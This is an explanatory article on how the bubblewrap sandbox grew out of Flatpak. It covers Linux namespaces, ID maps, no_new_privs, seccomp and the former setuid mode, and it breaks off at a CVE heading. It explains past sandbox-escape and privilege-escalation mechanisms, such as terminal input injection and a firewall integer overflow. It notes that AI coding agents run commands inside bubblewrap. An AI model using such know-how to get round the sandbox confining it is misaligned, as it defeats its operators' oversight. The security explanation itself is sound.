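# How bubblewrap grew out of Flatpak and became an unprivileged sandbox tool

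## The Linux features that an unprivileged sandbox uses

Bubblewrap (the command `bwrap`) is a small Linux program that starts another program with a restricted view of files, processes and the network. Flatpak, which distributes desktop applications, runs them inside Bubblewrap. Coding agents such as Codex CLI and Claude Code use it to confine the shell commands that an AI model chooses.

An ordinary user can run bubblewrap, even though it mostly works by changing the root directory and mounting filesystems, which Linux has traditionally reserved for the administrator.

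### Why only root may rearrange the file tree

On traditional Unix, a process with effective user ID 0 (root) bypasses the kernel's permission checks, and every other process is subject to all of them. Ordinary users sometimes need root's power, for instance to change their own password, and they get it through setuid root programs. These programs, such as `sudo` and `passwd`, are executable files that root owns and that are marked to run with root's power no matter who starts them. They trust certain files because of their location, such as the account list at `/etc/passwd` or the shared C library, `libc.so`.

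The system call `chroot` changes a process's root directory to a given directory, so the process's paths beginning with `/` start there. Child processes inherit the change, and it remains in effect when the process runs a new program, according to Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*.

If any user could call `chroot`, a user could gain root privileges by putting a modified `libc.so` in a directory, along with a hard link to a setuid root program. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so it has the same owner and setuid bit. The user would then call `chroot` on the directory and start the program, which would load the modified library and run the user's code as root. Walters (2011), in *chroot(2) and bind mounts as non-root*, gave this as the historical reason for the restriction. *No New Privileges Flag*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the example of a user replacing `/etc/passwd`,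 the account list that a privileged program consults. Once running as root, the attacker could also leave the chroot with three short commands.

Mounting raises the same problem on a larger scale. Mounting a filesystem attaches it at some place in the file tree. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at a second path, so `mount --bind /tmp/a /etc/shadow` puts `/tmp/a` where the system keeps its password hashes. Because processes normally share one list of mounts, any program on the machine that opened `/etc/shadow` would then read the substitute.

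Walters saw that the danger depends on two conditions that a program can remove. If the process can no longer gain privileges from setuid files, a false file tree can mislead only the user who built it. If the process also has its own list of mounts, its bind mounts don't affect anyone else. Walters posted a program that did both and asked readers to audit it, because it had to be setuid root to make the necessary system calls. His later tool, linux-user-chroot, is a distant ancestor of bubblewrap.

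### Capabilities

Since version 2.2, Linux has split root's authority into separate powers called capabilities, each of which a thread can hold or lack independently. The Linux man page *capabilities(7)* lists them all. `CAP_SYS_CHROOT` permits `chroot`. `CAP_NET_ADMIN` permits changes to network interfaces and firewall rules. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` permits mounting and unmounting, changing the hostname, creating most kinds of namespace and several dozen unrelated operations. It can plausibly be called "the new root", according to the page's notes to kernel developers.

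The split is meant to ensure that an attacker who takes over a program with one capability gets less power than an attacker who takes over a program with all of them. The benefit is smaller for a sandbox tool because it has to mount filesystems, which requires the broadest capability.

### Four namespaces

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. Four kinds matter for bubblewrap.

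A mount namespace has its own list of mounts, which starts as a copy of the previous namespace's list. The same files stay visible until the sandbox tool changes the copy. Bubblewrap starts from an empty filesystem in memory and adds only what its arguments name. If they leave out the home directory, a process in the sandbox can't access the SSH keys in `~/.ssh`.

New mounts can still pass between separate mount namespaces, according to Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*. If a mount is marked as shared, a new mount beneath it also appears in the other namespaces. The service manager systemd marks all mounts as shared when the machine starts. A sandbox tool therefore has to turn sharing off, or at least make it one-way, so that new mounts outside can appear in the sandbox without those made inside appearing outside.

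A PID namespace has its own numbering of processes. The user's web browser, for example, is not visible to a process inside the namespace, which therefore can't send it a signal to stop. Processes inside are still visible from outside. The first process in the namespace gets the number 1, and when it ends, the kernel kills all the rest. Tools such as `ps` list processes through the `/proc` directory, which shows the processes visible to the process that mounted it (Linux man-pages, *pid_namespaces*, 2026). The sandbox tool therefore has to mount a new `/proc`, because the host's `/proc` would still list the host's processes.

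An IPC namespace isolates System V objects and POSIX message queues, two older ways for programs to exchange data. A process inside the namespace cannot see a System V shared memory segment that a program outside created. Linux man-pages' *ipc_namespaces(7)* explains that programs find the objects in both mechanisms by something other than a file path.

A network namespace has its own network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers. A process inside no longer sees the machine's Wi-Fi or Ethernet interface. The namespace that bubblewrap creates has only a loopback device, which lets processes inside talk to each other but not to a database listening on the host's own loopback address. Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)* also lists abstract UNIX sockets, which are local connection points without a file path, among the things a network namespace isolates. Sockets with a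 path belong to the file tree, so if the launcher (the program that chooses bubblewrap's arguments) binds one into the sandbox, a process with no network can still connect to whatever is listening on it.

Creating any of these four takes `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which brings back the original problem: an ordinary user doesn't have it.

### User namespaces and the ID map

A user namespace gets around this by giving a group of processes its own set of user IDs, group IDs and capabilities. Since Linux 3.8, ordinary users have been able to create one without any capabilities. The process that creates it starts with every capability inside the new namespace and has none in the old one, according to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces* (2026).

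A new user namespace has no user IDs until a process writes a map into the file `/proc/<pid>/uid_map`. Take a user whose ID is 1000 and who writes this line:

```
1000 1000 1
```

The three numbers are the first ID inside the namespace, the ID outside that it maps to, and how many consecutive IDs the line covers. Here the line maps only ID 1000, to the same ID outside, so the user still appears as 1000. Root still owns its files, but its ID isn't mapped in this namespace, so the kernel reports their owner as 65534, its default for unmapped IDs.

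The kernel lets ordinary users write the map only once, with a single line, and the outside ID on that line must be their own. User 1000 can't write `0 0 1` to become the real root, or `1001 1001 1` to become another user, but can write `0 1000 1` to appear as root inside while remaining user 1000 outside.

The group map follows the same rules, but the user must also give up the system call that drops group memberships before writing the map. Some files grant less access to a group than to everyone else, so a user could otherwise gain access by leaving the group.

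So what can user 1000 now do? Every mount, PID, IPC or network namespace belongs to the user namespace in which its creator was at the time, and that is where the kernel looks for the capability when a process attempts something privileged. A process can ask for a user namespace and the other kinds in a single call. The kernel creates the user namespace first, and the others then belong to it. Over those the user has full power, and may:

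- call `chroot` and create bind mounts
- mount a fresh `/proc`, a `tmpfs` (a filesystem held in memory) and a few other types that involve no disk
- configure the network devices in the new network namespace

The process needs a new mount namespace as well as a new user namespace. With only a user namespace, it would still use the host's list of mounts, which it isn't allowed to change.

User 1000 gains no privileges outside the namespace. The user still can't set the system clock, load a kernel module, create a device or mount a disk, because no namespace the user owns governs those operations. File permissions also stay the same. The kernel translates IDs back to the host's numbering before checking each access, so `/etc/shadow` stays unreadable. Even `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, the capability to ignore file permissions, works only on files whose owner and group are both mapped. With the line above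 and its equivalent for groups, those are files that already belong to user 1000 and the user's own group.

The kernel also stops the user from undoing the administrator's mounts. If root has mounted an empty file over `/etc/shadow`, a process in the new namespaces can't unmount that file to read the original. It can mount another file on top, but only processes in its own mount namespace will see it. If root has made a bind mount read-only, the process can't make it writable again.

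When a process runs a new program, the kernel recalculates its capabilities, and a process whose user ID inside the namespace is not 0 normally loses them all. With the mapping `1000 1000 1`, a tool can therefore build the sandbox with full capabilities and start the confined program with none. With `0 1000 1`, the confined program would keep those capabilities unless the tool removed them first.

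User namespaces let ordinary users reach kernel code that only root could reach before, and flaws in that code led several distributions to switch the feature off.

### no_new_privs and seccomp filters

`no_new_privs` is a process flag, available since Linux 3.5, that prevents a process from gaining privileges by starting a new program. Any process can set it on itself. Its children inherit the flag, it persists when a new program starts, and nothing can clear it. A setuid root program still runs under the flag, but only with the privileges of the user who started it, and capabilities attached to an executable file no longer add privileges. The flag doesn't remove privileges a process already has, so a root process that sets it remains root.

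A seccomp filter is a small program in the BPF format that the kernel runs each time a process makes a system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and returns a value that determines what the kernel does, such as letting the call through, making it fail or killing the process. It can't follow an argument that points to text in memory, so it can't allow one file name and forbid another. It is better suited to blocking whole calls, such as the one that lets a process inspect and control another.

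Like a changed root directory, a seccomp filter stays in place when the process runs another program, so it could allow a similar attack. A user could install a filter that makes the system call for dropping root privileges do nothing and report success, then start a setuid root program that relies on that call. To prevent this, the kernel accepts a filter only from a process that has set `no_new_privs` or holds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in its user namespace, according to *seccomp(2)* in the Linux man-pages.

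### Whether user namespaces require no_new_privs

The kernel does not require a process to set the PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS flag to use a user namespace; bubblewrap sets it by design. Alexander Larsson, who started Flatpak, wrote incorrectly that "you need to set a process flag called PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS" when he described bubblewrap in *The flatpak security model*, a GNOME blog post for a general technical audience.

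The manual page on user namespaces does not list `no_new_privs` among the conditions for creating a namespace or writing its maps. Its example program creates the namespaces, writes the maps and starts a shell without setting the flag. In the sample session, user 1000 runs the program on Linux 3.8, and the shell gets a full set of capabilities and mounts its own `/proc`. The kernel's documentation of `no_new_privs` mentions the calls that create namespaces only as something that the flag might make available to ordinary users in the future.

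The kernel doesn't need the flag because the ID map already prevents the doctored library from gaining root's privileges. When a process in a user namespace starts a setuid program whose owner has no mapping there, the kernel silently ignores the setuid bit. Neither `1000 1000 1` nor `0 1000 1` maps the real root user. In the second map, ID 0 inside the namespace refers to user 1000 outside it. If a user builds a false file tree and runs `sudo` in it, `sudo` therefore runs with no more privilege than the user already had.

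Larsson may have been thinking of a rule that kernel developers proposed for `chroot` alone. In *Allow unprivileged chroot when safe*, Lutomirski (2012) defended a 44-line patch that would have let any process with `no_new_privs` call `chroot`. He wanted to build Ubuntu software on a Fedora machine without relying on a setuid program. Walters objected that someone with root privileges would still have to set up the mounts, and that the interesting case was a setup that needed no administrator at all. User namespaces later made that possible. Salaün (2021) proposed a similar patch in *Unprivileged chroot*. The September 2025 manual page for `chroot` still lists `CAP_SYS_CHROOT` as a requirement, with no exception for processes with `no_new_privs`.

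Bubblewrap sets the `no_new_privs` flag partly to turn off setuid programs, which its README describes as the traditional way out of a chroot. Inside a user namespace, the flag is a second barrier, because the ID map already makes the kernel ignore the setuid bit. On systems without user namespaces, bubblewrap itself had to be setuid root and there was no ID map, so only the flag blocked setuid programs. The flag also lets a process that has already given up `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` install a seccomp filter.

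## How xdg-app's helper became bubblewrap

Bubblewrap descends from two earlier programs. Colin Walters wrote linux-user-chroot for people who compile software. Alexander Larsson drew on it for xdg-app-helper, which started desktop applications. In 2016, the two of them and several colleagues turned that helper into bubblewrap.

### linux-user-chroot

The setuid program that Walters posted in December 2011 was called ostbuild-user-chroot and already had most of the options that linux-user-chroot later offered. He needed it to build an operating system. A build on an ordinary machine can accidentally use the wrong library, such as the host's `/usr/lib/libfoo.so` instead of the copy in `/home/walters/build`. A chroot that contains only the intended libraries prevents this.

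Walters rejected fakechroot, which imitates `chroot` without any privilege, partly because it was slow. A small test project took 35.3 seconds to build with it and 17.6 seconds with his own program, though both figures mostly measured the configuration step because of a compiler cache. Fakechroot also seemed to break parallel compilation. He rejected Debian's schroot because it required root to edit a configuration file, and he wanted something that worked from an ordinary account on a shared server. An administrator would install his program once, and any user could then run it on any directory.

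The user listed the bind mounts, chose whether to create new IPC, PID and network namespaces, and named a root directory and a program to run. The tool set all this up with root privileges, switched back to the user's ID and started the program. In August 2012, *linux-user-chroot 2012.2* (Walters, 2012) added the then-new `no_new_privs` flag. Walters knew of no hole that this closed, since the tool already disabled setuid files through a mount option, and he described the change as "belt and suspenders". Bubblewrap still sets the flag.

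Three years later, in *linux-user-chroot v2015.1*, Walters (2015) published a shell alias that ran every `make` command on his workstation inside the tool. The build had no network access and couldn't see other processes, but the alias used the host's `/` as the root directory, so the whole file tree stayed visible.

### xdg-app-helper

Larsson came to sandboxing from application packaging. Flatpak's *About Us* page dates his first bundling tool, Glick, to August 2007 and its successor, Glick 2, to November 2011. Glick packed an application into a single file. Glick 2 replaced some of Glick's workarounds with kernel namespaces, but applications still relied on the host's core libraries, so they could run on one distribution and fail on another. xdg-app solved this by supplying those libraries in a shared package called a runtime.

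According to the same page, work on xdg-app began in December 2014, and version 0.1 followed in March 2015. Larsson once wrote that the first version came out in 2014, but when a reader questioned this, he replied that development had started at the end of 2014 and the first public release was probably in 2015.

Larsson wanted to make applications available across Linux distributions and run them with as little access to the host as possible, as he explained in *xdg-app 0.5.0 released* (2016). A small program called xdg-app-helper limited that access by setting up the namespaces and mounts before an application started. Walters wrote in *Re: linux-user-chroot v2015.1* (2015) that some of the helper's initial setuid core came from linux-user-chroot.

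The helper kept linux-user-chroot's method but not its general-purpose command line. *Support both xdg-app-helper and linux-user-chroot* (Larsson, 2015) changed a build script for GNOME's runtimes so that it could use either program. For linux-user-chroot, the script specified every mount, including the runtime at `/usr`, a data directory at `/var` and the source code at `/self`. For xdg-app-helper, it passed the source directory with `-a`, the data directory with `-v` and the runtime as a plain argument. The helper's code determined where each of them was mounted, which was convenient for xdg-app but awkward for anyone who wanted a different layout.

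On 28 May 2015 Larsson (2015), in *xdg-app without setuid*, announced that the helper now used user namespaces and no longer needed setuid. By the next day he had restored the setuid version as a build option because some old distributions lacked user namespaces, though he recommended against it where there was a choice. Varda (2015), in *Re: xdg-app without setuid*, pointed out that Arch Linux refused to enable user namespaces even in new kernels, and that Debian and its derivatives required a change to a kernel setting first. That June, Larsson (2015), in *[ANNOUNCE] xdg-app*, presented the project to a wider audience as needing no root privileges and put the setuid fallback in a footnote.

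Walters, in turn, copied the helper's list of forbidden system calls into linux-user-chroot and suggested that the projects find a better way to share it. Larsson (2015), in *[PATCH] helper*, answered in September. Walters also expected the two lists to diverge, since a build needs fewer system calls than a desktop application, so linux-user-chroot can forbid more.

### The split in 2016

In a blog post, *Using bubblewrap in xdg-app*, Larsson wrote that the helper was "a bit too tied to xdg-app", although the same technique could keep a build from picking up files from the host, or run a service with fewer privileges than its user has. He and his colleagues therefore used its code to make a smaller, more generic program under Project Atomic, a Red Hat project for operating systems built around containers. Larsson wrote the post between 17 March and 18 May 2016, since it follows the announcement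 of xdg-app 0.5.0 on his blog and still uses the name xdg-app, which he dropped with the next major version.

In *Introducing bubblewrap*, Walters (2016) announced the tool to the Project Atomic mailing list on 5 May and admitted that the developers had brought it into the project without public discussion. He wanted to use it in build systems and, by default, in rpm-ostree, which assembles and updates operating system images from RPM packages. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and CentOS 7 didn't let ordinary users create user namespaces, so on those systems the tool had to be setuid root.

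Bubblewrap's maintainers explain in its README that existing container tools such as Docker and systemd-nspawn were unsuitable because they are for administrators, and a user with access to them can easily get a root shell on the host. The maintainers hoped that every container tool for ordinary users would share bubblewrap, but Sandstorm, Varda's platform for running web applications, kept its own sandbox code. Varda thought that switching made sense in principle but that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

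Larsson released Flatpak 0.6.0, the first version under that name, on 18 May 2016 (Larsson, 2016, *Announce: Flatpak 0.6.0*). It replaced xdg-app-helper with a bundled copy of bubblewrap, which Larsson planned to drop once distributions shipped bubblewrap themselves.

Bubblewrap 0.1.0 came out between the renaming and early June. Its *Release 0.1.0* notes credit Larsson with 95 of 152 commits and Walters with 28. The maintainers wrote that users of linux-user-chroot should "definitely try migrating now", although bubblewrap had not yet had a serious formal security review. They believed it was at least as secure as the older tool.

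On 21 June, Flatpak (2016) announced general availability and named Bubblewrap as its sandboxing utility. The sandbox was still unfinished, and Larsson promised that the next major release would be "all about sandboxing".

### Whether the code is older than user namespaces

According to the README, the original bubblewrap code "existed before user namespaces", but this is literally true only of linux-user-chroot. Walters posted his first program more than a year before Linux 3.8 opened user namespaces to ordinary users in February 2013.

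When Larsson started xdg-app, almost two years after Linux 3.8, the kernel already had user namespaces. His helper didn't use them at first, but by the time it became bubblewrap, it had used them by default for most of a year.

The statement makes more sense as a remark about what users could do on their own machines. The README cites Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and Debian Jessie as examples of production systems where ordinary users could not use user namespaces. On those systems, the setuid code did come first, so the maintainers suggested viewing bubblewrap as a setuid implementation of a subset of user namespaces.

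### An example command

The longest example in Larsson's post starts a shell that can use the host's programs but has no network and can't see the user's files. Its arguments, in order, are:

| Argument to `bwrap` | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--ro-bind /usr /usr` | Makes the host's programs and libraries visible, read-only |
| `--dir /tmp` | Creates an empty `/tmp` |
| `--proc /proc` | Mounts a new `/proc` |
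| `--dev /dev` | Provides a few harmless devices, such as `/dev/null` |
| `--ro-bind /etc/resolv.conf /etc/resolv.conf` | Makes the list of DNS servers visible, read-only |
| `--symlink usr/lib /lib` | Links `/lib` to the directory under `/usr`; two similar arguments do this for `/lib64` and `/bin` |
| `--chdir /` | Makes `/` the current directory |
| `--unshare-pid` | Creates a new PID namespace |
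| `--unshare-net` | Creates a new network namespace |
| `/bin/sh` | Names the program to start |

linux-user-chroot needed an existing directory to serve as the root, whereas bubblewrap builds a new one from these arguments. The links are necessary because `/bin/sh` would otherwise not exist: the program is in `/usr/bin`. Anything the shell writes to `/tmp` disappears when the last process in the sandbox ends.

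The command is an illustration rather than a careful policy. The DNS list is useless without a network. Because `--unshare-ipc` is missing, the shell shares the host's IPC namespace. It also stays connected to the user's terminal. If the kernel permits it and no seccomp filter blocks the request, a process in the sandbox can insert characters into the terminal's input as if the user had typed them, and the shell outside will then run them as a command. The README now recommends `--new-session` to prevent this attack (CVE-2017-5226).

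In another of Larsson's examples, `bwrap --ro-bind / / touch ~/foo`, `touch` fails because the whole file tree is read-only inside the sandbox. A different program started the same way could still read the user's SSH keys and send them over the network.

### A tool without a policy

Bubblewrap accepts both commands because it has no rule about what a sandbox must hide. According to the README, the arguments alone determine the level of protection, and the program that constructs them is responsible for its own security model. Some launchers use bubblewrap only to give a program a different arrangement of files, not to create a security boundary.

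Some of these decisions were hard-coded in both of bubblewrap's predecessors. xdg-app-helper had a fixed layout for applications. linux-user-chroot let users choose the mounts, but its seccomp rules were built in, and users could only select a version by number. bubblewrap instead takes a finished seccomp filter from the launcher, so Flatpak and a build system can forbid different system calls.

Bubblewrap also allows launchers to set up unsafe sandboxes. For example, a launcher can bind in an unfiltered socket for D-Bus, the message system that Linux desktop programs and services use to communicate. The confined program may then be able to run commands outside the sandbox through systemd. Flatpak puts a separate filtering program in front of D-Bus, but other launchers have to arrange their own protection.

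The maintainers argued that the division protects the host. A bug in a setuid program can give an ordinary user root's power, so they wanted as little code as possible to run with that power. They contrasted bubblewrap with Firejail, which combines a setuid tool with many desktop-specific features, such as support for the PulseAudio sound server. In Flatpak, the code for such features runs as the ordinary user, so a bug there may weaken the sandbox but doesn't make anyone root. Bubblewrap has stayed small. Debian counts 4,541 lines of C in the source package of version 0.11.0, which still had the setuid mode.

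Some readers of the Project Atomic list would have preferred no setuid program. Muayyad AlSadi suggested a system service that would do one small privileged job, such as configuring a container's network, at a user's request. Walsh (2016), in *Re: Introducing bubblewrap*, agreed that a service is sometimes better, but doubted that one could be as clean and easy for security researchers to test as bubblewrap.

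The case for a small program is strong when the goal is to stop users from becoming root, but weaker when it is to protect a user from the program in the sandbox. An auditor could find no fault in bubblewrap and still miss a launcher that exposes the whole home directory.

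## How bubblewrap worked as a setuid program

Until August 2026, the maintainers kept a setuid mode for systems that did not let ordinary users create user namespaces. In this mode, `bwrap` was installed setuid root.

### Why some systems closed user namespaces

Debian's kernels before version 5.10 (Debian 10 and earlier) supported user namespaces but by default didn't let ordinary users create them. According to Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements*, this was meant to reduce the kernel's attack surface, the code an attacker can reach. Debian 10 therefore normally installed `bwrap` setuid root. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 (RHEL 7) and Arch Linux also had user namespaces switched off.

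Lutomirski (2016) wrote in *Thoughts on tightening up user namespace creation* that distributions were nervous about user namespaces because these enlarge the attack surface and might let a user confuse another part of the system in some unforeseen way.

Some administrators wanted to turn off user namespaces, but their distribution's kernel had them built in, so they would have had to rebuild the kernel. In January 2016, Cook (2016), in *[PATCH v2] sysctl*, proposed a setting for these administrators, modelled on a restriction in Grsecurity, a set of patches that hardens the kernel.

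### CVE-2016-3135

Two days after Lutomirski's message, Cook replied with a new example, a flaw in the kernel code behind iptables, the Linux firewall, that was "made available to unprivileged users because of userns". Hawkes (2016) had reported it the same day in *Linux netfilter IPT_SO_SET_REPLACE memory corruption*. Two CVE entries concern the IPT_SO_SET_REPLACE call, and Larsson and the bubblewrap README both cite one of them, CVE-2016-3135, to explain why distributions restricted user namespaces.

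The call, `IPT_SO_SET_REPLACE`, gives the kernel a complete new table of firewall rules. The kernel adds the table's stated size to the size of its own header and reserves that much memory. On a 32-bit system, a sum above 4,294,967,295 wraps around to a small number. If the header takes 100 bytes and the caller states a size of 4,294,967,290, the kernel reserves only 94 bytes, then copies the caller's data into them and past the end, overwriting whatever else it stores there. Nemec (2016), in *CVE-2016-3135 kernel*, described this as an integer overflow that leads to heap corruption. On kernels up to 4.5.2, a local user could crash the machine or gain privileges, according to NIST's *CVE-2016-3135 Detail* (2016).

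Replacing the table requires `CAP_NET_ADMIN`. Before user namespaces, only root had that capability, and root had little to gain from the bug. With user namespaces, user 1000 can have it in a new network namespace and install firewall rules there. Those rules affect only that namespace's network, but the kernel stores every namespace's tables in the same memory, so the overflow damages the kernel that the whole machine runs on.

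The README calls this a vulnerability "introduced by userns", which is a little unfair, since the mistake was in the firewall code and user namespaces only exposed it. The flaw also can't explain RHEL 7's setting, because Red Hat shipped no 32-bit version of RHEL 7 and closed Nemec's report for that reason. The companion flaw, CVE-2016-3134, is a better example. The kernel failed to check certain offsets inside the table, and the description in Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-3134* (2016) does not limit the flaw to 32-bit systems.

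### From root's power to none

Bubblewrap gave up its privileges in phases. The developers explain the order in comments in Debian's *bubblewrap.c*, the main source file of version 0.11.0. They wanted to keep the setup phase from reading files the user couldn't read, and they had to work around several kernel quirks.

**Bubblewrap started as root but opened files as the user.** When user 1000 ran `bwrap`, the process had real user ID 1000 and effective user ID 0 (root). Linux also gives each process a filesystem user ID, which it uses to check file permissions and which normally follows the effective ID. Bubblewrap immediately set the filesystem ID to 1000. The system call that does this can't properly report a failure, so bubblewrap called it a second time to check the result.

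It then emptied its capability bounding set, which limits what a process can gain by starting another program, because it would never need capabilities after starting one. It kept six of its current capabilities, then set `no_new_privs` before reading the user's arguments.

Bubblewrap called `clone`, which starts a child process and can place it in new namespaces. The child always got a new mount namespace, plus any others the arguments requested. The developers kept the effective user ID at 0 until this call because the kernel records the creator's effective ID as the owner of a new user namespace. If the user running bubblewrap had owned the namespace, another of that user's processes could have taken over the child while it still had privileges, using `ptrace`, the system call for inspecting and controlling a process. This protection also prevented users from attaching a debugger to the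 finished sandbox from outside.

The parent stayed outside the sandbox. If there was a new user namespace, the parent wrote its ID maps, briefly switching its filesystem ID back to 0 because only root could write them. It then dropped all its privileges, signalled the child to continue and waited for the sandbox to end.

Changing from root to an ordinary user normally clears a process's capabilities. The child had the kernel keep them, changed its user ID to 1000 and reactivated its six capabilities. It gave up root's ID this early because of FUSE, which lets an ordinary program provide a filesystem, such as one that shows a remote server's files. By default, only the user who mounted a FUSE filesystem can read it, and even root gets an error. As user 1000, the child could bind a directory from that user's FUSE filesystem into the sandbox.

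**Drop everything.** Once the file tree was complete, the child gave up all its capabilities, applied any seccomp filter and started the confined program.

Which user bubblewrap acted as mattered most when it looked up paths. If user 1000 asked for `--bind /root/notes /notes`, bubblewrap failed because user 1000 couldn't look inside `/root`. A tool that looked up paths as root would have mounted the directory where the user could reach it, exposing any file that only the permissions on `/root` protected.

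A setuid tool could instead look up paths as root and check each one against a list. But the user might replace a harmless file with a symbolic link between the check and the mount. Bubblewrap's maintainers argue in the README that accessing files as the user "entirely closes" this kind of attack. The kernel checks each access as it happens, so there is no earlier check to get around.

### The six capabilities

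The developers state a purpose only for `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`. The system calls in the code account for the others.

| Capability | Use in bubblewrap |
|---|---|
| `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Creating namespaces, mounting filesystems, switching to the new root and setting the hostname |
| `CAP_SYS_CHROOT` | Calling `chroot` |
| `CAP_NET_ADMIN` | Configuring the loopback device in a new network namespace |
| `CAP_SETUID` | Changing permanently from root to the user, and writing the user ID map |
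| `CAP_SETGID` | Writing the group ID map |
| `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Reading the links in `/proc/<pid>/ns/`, which identify the sandbox's namespaces to the launcher |

`CAP_SYS_CHROOT` looks like a leftover. Bubblewrap's code from 2016 ended the setup with `chroot`, whereas version 0.11.0 uses `pivot_root`, which `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` already permits.

The 2016 code kept only the first three capabilities in the table. It gave up root's user ID at the start, so it didn't have to change user ID later, and the child wrote its own ID maps. Staying root until `clone` protected the child from the user's other processes, but the program then held more privileges for longer.

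The most important capability that bubblewrap left out was `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, which lets a process ignore file permissions. To keep away from root's files, bubblewrap also needed a filesystem ID other than 0, because a process with ID 0 could have read `/etc/shadow` as the file's owner even without that capability.

When bubblewrap created no user namespace, all six capabilities, including the very broad `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, applied to the host itself, and only the way bubblewrap used them limited their effects.

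### Two processes for the setup phase

Building the file tree includes many steps that need no privilege, such as creating directories, copying data into files and making symbolic links. In setuid mode, bubblewrap moved these steps into a separate process. After entering the new namespaces, the child forked again. One process dropped all its capabilities and went through the user's arguments in order. The other kept its capabilities and waited for requests from the first over a socket.

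Each request was at most 8 kilobytes long and contained an operation number, some flags and up to two strings, usually paths. The privileged process carried out the request and sent back one byte, and the unprivileged process then went on to the next step.

For `--ro-bind /usr /usr`, the unprivileged process checked that the host's `/usr` was a directory, created an empty `usr` directory in the new tree and requested a read-only bind mount of the host's `/usr` onto it. For `--dir /tmp`, it created the directory itself and sent no request. `--dev /dev` took at least eight requests: one to mount a tmpfs, six to bind devices such as `/dev/null`, and one to mount devpts, the filesystem that provides terminals.

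The privileged process could perform only a fixed list of operations. In 2016 it could make bind mounts and mount `/proc`, tmpfs, devpts and mqueue, which shows POSIX message queues as files. By version 0.11.0 the developers had added operations to create overlay mounts, make a mount read-only and set the hostname.

Because the process sending the requests was less trusted, the developers wanted every request to affect only the sandbox's own namespaces, and they noted why they considered most of the operations safe:

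- Bind mounts appear only in the sandbox's mount namespace. They had to be recursive, meaning that they include any mounts beneath the directory. If root has hidden `/srv/private` under an empty mount, a non-recursive bind of `/srv` would leave out the cover and reveal the files below it.
- The developers assumed that mounting `/proc`, tmpfs, devpts and mqueue inside the namespace is safe.
- Making a mount read-only can only take access away.
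- Setting the hostname is safe only if the sandbox has its own UTS namespace, the kind that holds the hostname. Bubblewrap checked this when it read the arguments, and the privileged process checked again in case someone managed to send it a forged request.

The privileged process had no such second check for overlay mounts, so it would mount an overlay for anyone who could send it a request. This contributed to a flaw that Larsson fixed in April 2026.

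The split limited the harm a mistake could do in the longer, more complicated part of the setup, because that part ran with only the user's own rights. Argument parsing happened before the split and ran with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, so the developers wrote "take lots of care" above that code. They also limited the number of arguments to 9,000, citing an attack that Google's Project Zero had published in 2014.

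### What setuid mode refused

Several options worked only when bubblewrap ran without setuid:

- **Overlay mounts.** `--overlay` and its variants combine several directories so that they appear as one. Bubblewrap stopped with an error if a user requested one in setuid mode. Larsson (2026), in *Don't run the privilege separated code dumpable*, later named overlay mounts as a way to gain privileges there.
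- **`--userns` and `--userns2`.** These make bubblewrap join an existing user namespace. The developers thought this was probably safe even in setuid mode, but of little use. Root owned the namespaces that setuid bubblewrap created, so the user couldn't have accessed them to join them.
- **`--disable-userns`.** This stops the confined program from creating user namespaces of its own, in which it could rearrange its file tree. The manual page, Arch Linux's *bwrap*, lists it as not working in the setuid version. The loss mattered less on a system that already denied user namespaces to ordinary users.
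- **Retained capabilities.** `--cap-add` lets the confined program keep chosen capabilities, and in setuid mode bubblewrap accepted it only from root. Without a user namespace, a user who kept `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` would have had it on the host.
- **`--size`.** This sets the size of a tmpfs.

The restrictions caused problems for some applications. For example, the Flatpak version of the Chromium browser did not work with a setuid `bwrap`, according to Debian.

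### Whether the subset was safer

Larsson argued on GNOME's blog that the subset of user namespaces that setuid bubblewrap offered was "in many ways" safer than the full feature. His example was CVE-2016-3135, a bug that nobody could reach through bubblewrap because it doesn't set up iptables. He added that even if bubblewrap did, it wouldn't pass untrusted data to iptables.

If a distribution let unprivileged users create user namespaces, any program they ran, including a malicious one that never used bubblewrap, could create one and call any kernel code that accepted the capabilities inside it. If the distribution instead kept user namespaces closed and installed bubblewrap as a setuid program, the malicious program could only use the handful of operations that bubblewrap offered, and bubblewrap fixed most of their details. For instance, it always mounted a tmpfs with options that made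 the kernel ignore setuid bits and device files there.

A bug in a setuid program can give an ordinary user root access. If bubblewrap runs without setuid, a bug in it gives the user at most some control over namespaces they could have created anyway. Debian called the choice of whether to install bubblewrap setuid "a trade-off between different security risks" and named two past bubblewrap bugs that had given users root access.

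The post *user namespaces*, sent to Arch Linux's general mailing list, went further and called this the worst consequence of Arch's decision to leave the feature out. It said developers had used setuid as a replacement and had "failed to do this securely". Its example was Firejail, and it attributed six CVE entries to Firejail's last release alone. That is good evidence against setuid sandboxes in general, but weaker evidence against bubblewrap, whose maintainers had kept their program small to avoid Firejail's design.

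Eric Biederman, the main developer of user namespaces, objected to turning them off. In his answer to Cook's patch, archived by Openwall (2016), he wrote that most of the recent trouble he had seen came from other kernel interfaces, whose problems user namespaces amplified. He also argued that turning the feature off would take sandboxing away from ordinary programs and make browsing with Chrome, for example, less safe. Setuid bubblewrap addressed part of this objection by giving ordinary programs a sandbox on systems where they could not create one themselves, though it could not help programs that needed an option on the refused list.

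Larsson's argument seems right for the machines he described, where ordinary users could not create user namespaces and that stayed true. It fails where they can, because an attacker can then reach the kernel's bugs directly, and a setuid `bwrap` only adds bugs of its own. More and more machines came to allow this. Ubuntu's kernels have let ordinary users create user namespaces since at least version 18.04. Debian's have done so by default since Linux 5.10, when its bubblewrap package also stopped installing `bwrap` setuid root.

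## Why the setuid mode was removed in 2026

Researchers found three flaws in bubblewrap's setuid mode, in 2016, 2020 and 2026, and each could give an ordinary user root privileges. None of them affected systems where `bwrap` was installed without setuid. Few systems still used the mode when the third flaw was found, and the maintainers removed it.

### CVE-2016-8659

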